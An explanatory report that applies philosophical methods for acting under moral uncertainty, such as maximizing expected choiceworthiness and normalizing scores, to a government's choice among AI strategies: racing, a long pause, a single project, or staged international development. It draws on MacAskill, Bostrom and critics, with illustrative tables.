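# Choosing an AI strategy when unsure what counts as success: methods from moral uncertainty

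## The decision and why it needs a method

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about what will happen. Someone can know every relevant fact about a choice and still be morally uncertain because she does not know, for example, how much the interests of strangers or of people living centuries from now should count. Catholic theologians debated how to act in such cases between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Analytic philosophers returned to the question only in the late twentieth century. Their methods apply to any decision on which a person's own moral views conflict, including how to handle the arrival of AI systems more capable than people.

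Suppose a senior official must choose which of three AI strategies her government will support. Governments could halt the development of the most capable systems, put all of that development under a single project, or let companies compete under whatever regulation governments can agree on. When she asks her advisers which is best, their answer depends on the standard of success. If the aim is to avoid extinction, and the danger comes mostly from haste, the halt looks strong. It looks weaker if the aim is the best future people could reach, since it might become permanent. A single project could be safer than a race but still leave most of the world without a say in it. Better forecasts would improve these judgements, but even with perfect forecasts she would have to decide which standard to apply.

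### Four standards of success

The transition to advanced AI meets the standard of survival if humanity comes through it alive and in charge of its own future. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, counts anything that soon locks the world into a future of almost no value as a failure of survival. This includes a takeover by valueless AI that leaves people alive. The case for putting survival first is that every other good depends on it, its loss is permanent, and people with very different ideals can agree on it.

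Flourishing is a more demanding standard, under which the transition goes well only if the future achieves a large share of the value it could have had. MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how good a surviving future is. For illustration, he supposes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then add 2 percentage points of value (20% of 10%), while making surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the lower of the two starting figures to its maximum always adds more value, so the argument for prioritizing flourishing fails, as MacAskill grants, for someone who thinks catastrophe very likely.

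A third standard is fairness, which means dividing the risks and benefits of the transition in a way that one could justify to each person. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including billions of people who own no part of an AI company and cannot vote in the countries where those companies operate. On this view, exposing them to that risk for someone else's gain wrongs them even if the transition goes well.

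Under the process criterion, the transition goes well if people make the large choices through a procedure that those affected could accept as legitimate. This is a separate criterion only for someone who thinks people have a claim to a say in what happens to them, whatever the result. MacAskill favours "viatopia", a state of society where many futures remain open and people make major decisions reflectively, because nobody yet knows what the best future looks like. This is a reason to value good procedure for where it leads, so it belongs to flourishing.

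### Pause, centralization and lock-in

A pause is a deliberate, enforced halt or delay in developing the most capable AI systems. The most prominent proposal of 2026 is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in the US Congress in September. It combines a pause with a ban. Advanced development would stop until a new federal agency had clear rules and a review process in place, but superintelligence would stay illegal after that. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.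 Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, largely out of concern for human survival. One Google DeepMind engineer considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have a milder idea, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

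Centralization means putting frontier AI development under a single project or authority. MacAskill sketched one version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought in January 2026. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Nine founding countries would build AGI together and ban frontier training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill tentatively supports the plan because a monopoly would give more time to manage dangerous systems and the governments could check one another. He concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible arrangement.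 The plan gives up some fairness for what he hopes is a better chance of survival, and whether that is worth it is a moral question. Ackerman also argues for central control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), but out of worry that oligarchs now hold a dangerous technology.

Opponents of central control want some form of competition. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against central control, starting from the observation that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political management. The heads of the leading companies have asked for more regulation than these opponents want, but nothing close to a merger. In July, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body (Constantin, *AI's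 biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026).

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power so that later people cannot change them. People seldom propose it by name, although someone sure of having found good institutions might well want to make them permanent. More often, people fear it as a side effect. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on a talk Altman gave to OpenAI staff. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), the endgames were an international inspectorate, a merger or consortium of the main laboratories, and a single firm whose self-improving AI makes it strong enough to deprive all its rivals of hardware. The last comes close to lock-in, and Altman called it terrible. He prefers the inspectorate, but he told staff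 that OpenAI must not fall behind. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) adds that no laboratory has agreed to merge.

A law with no end date is not lock-in in this sense if a later legislature can repeal it. MacAskill's draft treaty goes further by making its own terms provisional. Its members would have to negotiate definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

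### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values

Two people can disagree about a pause because they forecast differently. MacAskill cites a survey in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the risk of human extinction this century at 1%. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential catastrophe, a broader category. People whose estimates differ that much may well disagree about a pause even if they want the same outcome. They could also disagree about whether a pause would hold, or whether safety research would make use of the time. These are all empirical uncertainties, so evidence bears on them directly.

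Suppose they agree on every forecast. Both expect a long pause to cut the risk of extinction by a few percentage points and to leave the world poorer, and less free to change course, for generations. One still supports the pause and the other does not, because they weigh survival against flourishing differently. More evidence about AI will not settle this disagreement. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with a carbon tax. A government might know exactly how much the tax will cost people alive today and how much it will help later generations, and still not know whether to impose it. This report is only about this second kind of disagreement, which one person can also have with themselves.

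A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a view is correct. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a view favours an option, all things considered. Some views only rank the options, while others also imply how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues count partial moral theories and single considerations as views, as well as complete theories, so the four criteria can count as views too. Someone who is certain that all four matter, and in what proportions, is not morally uncertain in this sense. She has one view with four components, and only needs to forecast the outcomes and do the arithmetic.

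### Whether moral uncertainty should affect the choice

Some philosophers deny that this kind of uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do. Elizabeth Harman argues that the moral truth determines how a person should act, even if she is unsure what it is, and that a sincere but false moral belief does not excuse wrongdoing in the way a factual mistake can. Brian Weatherson objects to the motive for hedging between moral theories. He argues that a good person cares about other people's lives and freedom, whereas someone who hedges seems to care about being in the right. Brian Hedden doubts that there is a further "ought" that depends on a person's moral credences.

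Andrew Sepielli replies that a person who does not know which moral view is true cannot use the true one to guide her choice, so she needs some other way to choose in the meantime. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) adds two cases. In the first, Jane would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral importance but is not certain. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animals in fact do not matter. In the second, Sophie is sure she should not eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual doubt counted, she would have to find out which kind she had before she could decide what to order, which MacAskill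 and Ord reasonably find bizarre.

Weatherson also offers a counterexample. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art won't move him, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Stopping has no downside, yet walking past doesn't seem to be a mistake. MacAskill and Ord reply that stopping does have a downside, because it takes time. If Bob instead had two equally long routes home, and one went past fine buildings he had never seen, taking the scenic one would seem right.

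Harman may still be right about blame after these replies, because using a careful method may not excuse an official who does something terrible. But Harman's point does not help the official choose, because an instruction to do whatever the true morality requires is no use to her if she cannot tell what it requires.

### Two simple rules and why they fail

The simplest method is to follow the view one thinks most likely, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. A related method, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, adding up credence across views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give an example in which the two methods recommend different dinners. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, which favours the pork pie she would most enjoy. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but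 not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. She orders the pie under My Favourite Theory, but under My Favourite Option she orders linguine with clams, because it is permissible on views that together hold half her credence.

My Favourite Theory depends on how one counts views. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare, and 10% confident in egoism, the view that one should serve one's own interests. If she divides her confidence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it, each gets 9%, less than egoism's 10%, so under the rule she should act as an egoist. The four criteria can be divided just as easily. If an official who leans towards flourishing splits her confidence between two conceptions of it, another criterion could become her favourite, even if both conceptions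 recommend the same AI strategy.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose counting two theories as one only if the person is certain of never facing a choice where the two differ. MacAskill and Ord reply that real people would then have very little credence in any one theory. They describe someone who is almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but unsure exactly how much more, so she spreads her confidence over 98 versions at 1% each. Utilitarianism, at 2%, becomes her favourite, and under the rule she must follow it even when it conflicts with a conclusion she is 98% sure of.

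Splitting views does no harm to My Favourite Option, since the fragments add up again. Its trouble shows over a series of choices. MacAskill and Ord give an example with three views and four options, where higher numbers mean more choiceworthy:

| View | Credence | Option A | Option A′ | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 33% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| View 2 | 33% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
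| View 3 | 34% | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A person who holds A and can swap it for B will do so, because two of the three views favour B. She will then swap B for C, and C for A′. Each swap was the choice most likely to be right, yet she ends with an option that every view ranks below A. An official who revisits AI policy every year, comparing a different pair of proposals each time, could go through the same cycle.

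Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the official has 51% credence in a view on which a pause is a slight mistake, and 49% in a view on which refusing to pause is gravely wrong. Under either rule, she would refuse. Pausing would slightly raise her chance of acting wrongly but remove the risk of a grave wrong, and most people would make that trade if their uncertainty were about facts.

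Compromises fare worst under both rules. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor, Susan, has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman the whole vial saves her at a welfare level of 50, giving it to the chimpanzee saves the animal at 100, and splitting it leaves each at 49. Susan is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's or not at all. If it counts for nothing, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49; if it counts in full, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. Splitting the vial loses at most 2 points whichever view is right, while either alternative could lose 50. But both rules exclude the split because it is not the best option on either view. They would also exclude any AI strategy that is nearly the best by all four criteria but the very best by none. To consider such a strategy, the official needs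 to know how far each option falls short by each criterion, which requires scoring the options as well as ranking them.

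## Setting out the options and scoring them under each criterion

An official can use a table to see how far each AI strategy falls short by each criterion. Each row is a strategy, each column is a moral view with a credence attached, and each cell holds a score. She should settle the strategies first, then the views, then the credences, and fill in the scores last, because if she already knew which strategy the scores favoured, she might adjust her credences to suit.

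### Listing whole strategies

"Pause" is too vague to score. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes three kinds of pause with different dangers. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause then ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government can impose a moratorium, which may last too long or, if it exempts national security, push the work into the military. An international ban with strict verification could prevent that shift to the military, but it leaves nowhere for development to continue, so it is more likely to become permanent. Each entry in the table should therefore specify who acts, for how long, and what happens afterwards.

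The running example has four strategies. In Race, competing developers continue without pausing. Long pause is a ten-year international halt verified by inspectors. Single project puts development under one state, which makes an early and permanent choice of the values that will govern the future. In Staged, several countries develop AI together and stop for short periods at capability thresholds set in advance. Every settlement they reach expires unless they renew it.

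Staged is a compromise, and the list needs compromises because no method can select a strategy that is not on it. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025), van de Poel argues that moral uncertainty can itself be a reason to devise new options, such as ones that people can adjust as they learn more. The official also has to be realistic about what she controls, because the four rows assume that governments carry out the strategy. If she can only campaign for a treaty, she should score the campaign, including the chance that it fails or produces a bad treaty.

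### Survival as a means and as an end

Someone who cares about flourishing already cares about survival, since people have to survive to have a good future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives MacAskill's calculation as a formula:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance of surviving this century, and F is the expected value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one. If S is 80% and F is 10%, as MacAskill supposes, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one, and removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%. *Introducing Better Futures* points out that raising F to just 12.5% would do as much good (0.8 × 0.125 = 10%).

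With this model, the official could easily count survival twice. Suppose a cautious strategy gives S = 95% and F = 10%, and a bolder one gives S = 80% and F = 12.5%. The bolder strategy is slightly better by the flourishing criterion, at 10% against 9.5%. She then adds a survival column, only because a good future depends on survival. The cautious strategy scores much higher in that column and, if she has given it enough credence, ranks first overall. But the flourishing scores already included the 15-point difference in survival. If she has no other reason to care about survival, she should drop the column and give its credence to flourishing.

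To find out, she can ask whether survival would still matter to her if she knew the future would achieve very little of its potential. It might, because she thinks it would be terrible for everyone now alive to die, or because she thinks humanity continuing matters in itself. Only the credence that rests on reasons like these belongs in a separate survival column.

Multiplying S by F can also mislead, because the two may depend on each other. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% for F and 20% for the risk. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, where there is much less to save. The future she rescues is worth 1.9% on average, so preventing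 a catastrophe achieves only about a fifth of what the simple product suggests. Forethought grants that some correlations might run the other way. In either case, the official should estimate S and F together for each kind of world, then average the results.

### Survival for whose sake?

Caring about the people now alive and caring about the continuation of humanity can lead to opposite policies. Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, here meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. All of them will die within decades unless medicine advances enormously, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring that advance. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

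In the simplest version of his model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

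(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would give people only 20 extra years (60 instead of 40), the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Waiting may be better than either choice if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk of failure falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes. At some point, another year of research no longer saves enough expected life to make up for that year's deaths. Setting the derivative of life expectancy to zero shows that this happens when the remaining risk has fallen to

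(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is no higher than | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
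| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except for the 31 years. The published table has 14.3 there, apparently by mistake. The 31 years and the second column are calculated from the formula. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when there is still a 19% chance that everyone will die.

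If all that matters is instead whether humanity survives, individual deaths during the delay don't count, and the only reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a figure assumed only for comparison, and a starting risk of 50% falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is below 1%. Both calculations use the same forecasts about AI. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

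The best launch date in the model also depends on other assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, but if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. In a more elaborate version of the model, researchers make rapid progress on safety once they have an AGI-capable system to study, but the progress soon slows. The best policy is then often to build that system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

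Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to less cooperative countries or secret programmes. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends. Enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

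In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the passage that sets the impersonal view aside a "deniability clause". In his opinion, it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that the model measures people's welfare and mostly ignores their preferences. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. He finds no mention of consent in Bostrom's paper, and he thinks nobody should take such a step unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

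Online readers of the paper made similar complaints. Several said that existing people care about their descendants and humanity's future, so an analysis on their behalf should count that concern. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out separately because it may be one component of a more plausible view, or one group in a moral parliament (an imagined assembly of moral views). He responded to the point about consent by saying that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper as support for acceleration.

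One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, this delays the launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. So the recommendation to accept high risks depends on giving future people no weight. Other readers thought that Bostrom had neglected outcomes worse than death and the chance of extending life through medicine without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

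The reader who tested the 10% sacrifice also pointed out that the model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. The second option seems monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same.

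The critics are right that the moral premise largely determines the conclusion, but Bostrom's reply is sensible for someone filling in a table. If the official gives some credence to the person-affecting view, she should give it its own column rather than blending it with a concern for humanity's continuation. Its scores would still depend on her forecasts. For example, a ten-year pause is about the right length on this view if the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, but much too long if the starting risk is 20%.

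### Process as a score or as a constraint

Häggström's demand for consent is hard to turn into a score. Someone who accepts it might believe that no government or company may take such a risk on everyone's behalf without their consent, however well things turn out. Such a constraint divides strategies into permissible and impermissible ones. Van de Poel observes that rule-based theories fit this division naturally, but utilitarianism does not. He adds that moral theories usually rank options without supplying numbers, so whoever draws up the table has to construct them.

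Every way of turning a constraint into a number distorts it. If permissible strategies score 100 and impermissible ones score 0, a large enough gain on the other criteria can outweigh a violation, which the constraint was supposed to rule out. An infinitely negative score would prevent this, but a process view with a credence of 0.01 could then veto a strategy that every other view favoured. The official could also strike out the impermissible strategies before scoring the rest, but this would treat a view she gives a credence of 0.2 as certain.

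Risk makes constraints even harder to apply. Kantians hold that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and Van de Poel asks what they should say about a 1% probability of breaking this rule. The same difficulty arises with a single project that might not obtain other countries' consent before it becomes irreversible.

The running example uses a graded standard instead. A strategy scores well on process if the people it affects have a say in it and later people can revise it. This suits someone who thinks legitimacy comes in degrees. Someone who believes in an absolute constraint should check separately whether the strategy she chooses violates it. Some process standards also limit who may make the choice at all. Even on the graded standard, a strategy's score depends on how governments adopt it as well as on what it does. A halt that two great powers imposed on everyone else would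 score lower than the same halt under a widely ratified treaty.

### Two meanings of fairness

Fairness can mean fair shares of the benefits of AI or a fair way of exposing people to its risks. On benefits, Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worse off should bring the launch forward, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a dangerous launch and many of them cannot wait for a safer one. The conclusion changes if being badly off means dying before about 70, because the young then have the strongest claim to priority and waiting is better for them. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks extra years in old age have little value mainly when health is poor.

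Van de Poel lists several competing principles for judging exposure to risk. The traditional test in risk analysis is whether the total benefits outweigh the total risks, whoever bears them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Other principles require informed consent, or forbid anyone to hold arbitrary power over which safe options other people have. The running example already covers consent and arbitrary power under process, so including them under fairness would be double counting again. Hansson's principle fits the fairness column better.

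If the official finds both meanings of fairness plausible, she can divide her credence between them. The following scores are invented, like all those in the running example:

| Meaning of fairness | Race | Long pause | Single project | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair shares of benefits | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Fair exposure to risk | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Race does well on benefits, because competition soon brings people cheap new medicines and services. It does badly on exposure, because developers endanger people who have no share in their gains. Long pause does the reverse. If the official gave each option a single fairness score without defining fairness, she could easily judge Race by one of these standards and Long pause by the other.

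### Assigning credences and keeping forecasts out of them

The official's credence in survival is her confidence that survival is the right standard. It is separate from her estimate of the risk of extinction and from the share of voters who put survival first. To find it, she can imagine choosing between two bets with the same prize. One pays if survival is the right standard, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from an urn of 40 red balls and 60 black ones. If she has no preference, her credence is 0.4. Nobody could ever settle the first bet, so the exercise only helps her notice how confident she already is.

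Moral arguments can then change the credence assigned to a view. For example, Elliott (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues against every version of the person-affecting idea that, other things being equal, people may create happy lives but need not. He contends that the narrow versions must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts about a single case. Someone persuaded by this should lower her credence in such views, even if she has learned nothing new about AI.

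New facts about AI should usually not change these credences. If the official comes to doubt that countries would respect a long pause, she should lower Long pause's survival score, not her credence in the survival criterion. Lowering the credence would also give less weight to the survival scores of Staged and Single project, which her doubt does not concern.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, defend a different approach. They argue that a theory which judges actions by their consequences deserves less credence where the consequences are hard to predict. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left-hand room or a patient in the right-hand room. They adjust the credences separately for each action, and the result can be odd:

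| Theory | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Under act utilitarianism, one calculates the consequences of each action, whereas under two-level utilitarianism, one normally follows rules and calculates only when they fail. The left-hand room ranks higher under both theories, but the right-hand room has the higher average. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can overturn a unanimous ranking in this way. They regard this as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it necessarily counts against the adjustment.

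This would be a serious drawback for the official, because she could choose Race even though all four of her criteria ranked Staged above it. She can avoid this by keeping the same credences for every strategy and letting unreliable forecasts affect only the scores. A weighted average can then never overturn a unanimous ranking.

Van de Poel makes a deeper objection, arguing that credences presuppose that only one moral theory is right, when different theories may each describe part of what matters. Someone who is sure that van de Poel is correct can still fill in the table, using weights instead of credences. Most people are probably somewhere between these two views. For instance, an official could be sure that fairness and survival both matter but doubt that process matters apart from its results.

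### The illustrative table

The credences and scores below are invented to show how the methods work. Under each criterion, the worst of the four strategies scores 0 and the best scores 100.

| Strategy | Survival (credence 0.4) | Flourishing (0.2) | Fairness (0.2) | Process (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Long pause | 100 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Single project | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
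| Staged | 55 | 60 | 100 | 70 |

A score of 0 means only that a strategy comes last of the four, not that it is worthless, so adding a fifth strategy could change the other scores. How 100 points of survival compare with 100 points of fairness depends on how one rescales the scores, so the shared range doesn't mean that they matter equally. The credences add up to 1, which leaves none for views that the official has overlooked, and a more careful table would reserve some for them.

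The survival column is about the continuation of humanity, not the life expectancy of people now alive. Race comes last because competitors have little time to make dangerous systems safe. Long pause comes first because it gives researchers ten years, assuming inspectors can enforce it. A single project can slow down without worrying about rivals, but nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. Staged scores slightly lower because its pauses are short and its members might leave. Someone who agreed with Bostrom that safety research progresses fastest just after AGI becomes possible might score Staged higher, because a short pause at the right moment could achieve much of what a long one would.

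The fairness scores are the averages worked out above. Staged ranks first because its members share both the benefits and the dangers, while Single project reserves the benefits for one state and exposes everyone to the danger.

Long pause scores highest on process because many countries agree to it and it leaves the largest decisions to future people. Staged also lets future people reconsider, but its members make important choices for non-member countries. Race leaves most decisions to companies, although legislatures can still change the rules. Single project comes last because one state permanently decides for everyone.

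Long pause comes last on flourishing, although flourishing depends partly on survival, because the halt could become permanent or its enforcement could leave the world less free. Suppose Race gives an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Even if Long pause raised the chance of survival to 90%, it would score lower than Race if its surviving future were worth less than about 8.9% of the best feasible one, because 0.9 × 8.9% is roughly 0.8 × 10%.

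Single project scores 100 on flourishing because it is assumed to have a small chance of reaching a near-best future, which the other strategies would almost certainly miss. Suppose that, if humanity survives, Single project has a 10% chance of a future worth 100% and a 90% chance of one worth 5%, for an average of 14.5%. If Staged reliably leads to a future worth 12%, Single project is ahead, given similar chances of survival. But if Single project's chance of a near-best future is only 5%, its average drops to 9.75% and Staged is ahead.

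Many people who care about flourishing would reject the assumption. MacAskill favours a viatopia, which keeps many futures open, over a state that fixes its values early and is likely to fix the wrong ones. Anyone who agrees with him should give Single project a much lower flourishing score, perhaps the lowest of the four.

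## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and the problem of a common scale

The most widely discussed way to choose from such a table is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). The official multiplies each strategy's score under a criterion by her credence in that criterion, adds up the results, and chooses the strategy with the highest total. For an option A and n views, the formula is

EC(A) = C₁ × W₁(A) + C₂ × W₂(A) + … + Cₙ × Wₙ(A)

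Here C₁ is her credence in the first view, W₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A under that view, and so on. The invented scores in the illustrative table give these totals:

| Strategy | Survival (0.4) | Flourishing (0.2) | Fairness (0.2) | Process (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 40 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 72 |
| Staged | 22 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 68 |
| Single project | 24 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
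| Race | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

Long pause wins by 4 points, even though it comes last on flourishing.

### The case for averaging

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) extends expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty, to moral uncertainty. Expected utility theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability. MacAskill and Ord argue that the same rule should apply whatever the uncertainty is about. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, notes that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections.

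MacAskill and Ord argue that people can assign probabilities to moral views, as they do to factual claims, even if moral truths are necessary and a correct view could not have been incorrect. They compare this to a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been anything else, but someone who has not worked it out should still treat the probability of a 7 as one in ten and pay up to $1 for the bet. They add that their argument does not depend on plain averaging, since anyone who thinks people should give extra weight to bad outcomes when uncertain about the facts can give them the same extra weight when uncertain about morality.

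MEC also takes account of how much is at stake, which My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option do not. Makins imagines a lottery winner deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. She has 0.4 credence in an impartial view, on which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10, and 0.6 credence in a view that favours relatives, on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Weighted by credence, the totals are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. Under MEC she should therefore give to the charity, even though she thinks it more likely that she should favour her family, because far more is at stake on the impartial view.

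Under MEC, a very unlikely view can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) rejects MEC as the basic method for this reason.

### What the 0-to-100 scale assumes

The recommendation to the lottery winner depends on the units used to score each view. A moral view may imply that one difference in choiceworthiness is twice as large as another, but choiceworthiness has no natural unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dividing both of the impartial view's scores by 100 leaves everything that view implies unchanged. But the charity now scores 10 on that view and the family 0.1, so the totals become 28 for the charity and about 36 for the family, which reverses the recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies MEC to AI systems that learn from rewards, gives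 the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". Unless someone converts the units, the second theory gets far too much weight.

The official's table has the same problem, though it is harder to see. She scored the worst strategy 0 and the best 100 under every criterion, which assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under each. This assumption was harmless while she was only recording how far each strategy fell short, but it affects the result once she adds scores across columns.

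Long pause gains 18 points over Staged on survival and 6 on process, but loses 12 on flourishing and 8 on fairness. This 4-point lead is fragile, even if the stakes change in only one column at a time. Staged wins if the stakes for flourishing are more than a third higher than the table assumes, or those for fairness more than 50% higher. It also wins if the stakes for survival are less than about 78% of the assumed level, or those for process less than a third of it.

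### Equal range and equal variance

A normalization is a rule for putting the scores of different views on one scale. The table uses equal range, which gives every view the same distance between its best and worst options. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral uncertainty and compared it to elections, where every vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of rule was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one.

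In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a less arbitrary rule by asking which one gives an equal say to views held with equal credence. They argue that equal range fails this test when a view sorts almost every action into two groups. In their example, a woman is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If she applies equal range to all possible actions, lying is as bad under the ban as condemning ten billion people to agony is under utilitarianism. MEC then implies that she should not lie, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

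Some philosophers prefer to put moral views on a common scale by giving their scores equal variance, which takes every option into account. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose two views have scores that span the same range, but one is a ban that puts actions at the two extremes and the other scores most actions close together. The ban has the larger variance, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks its scores more.

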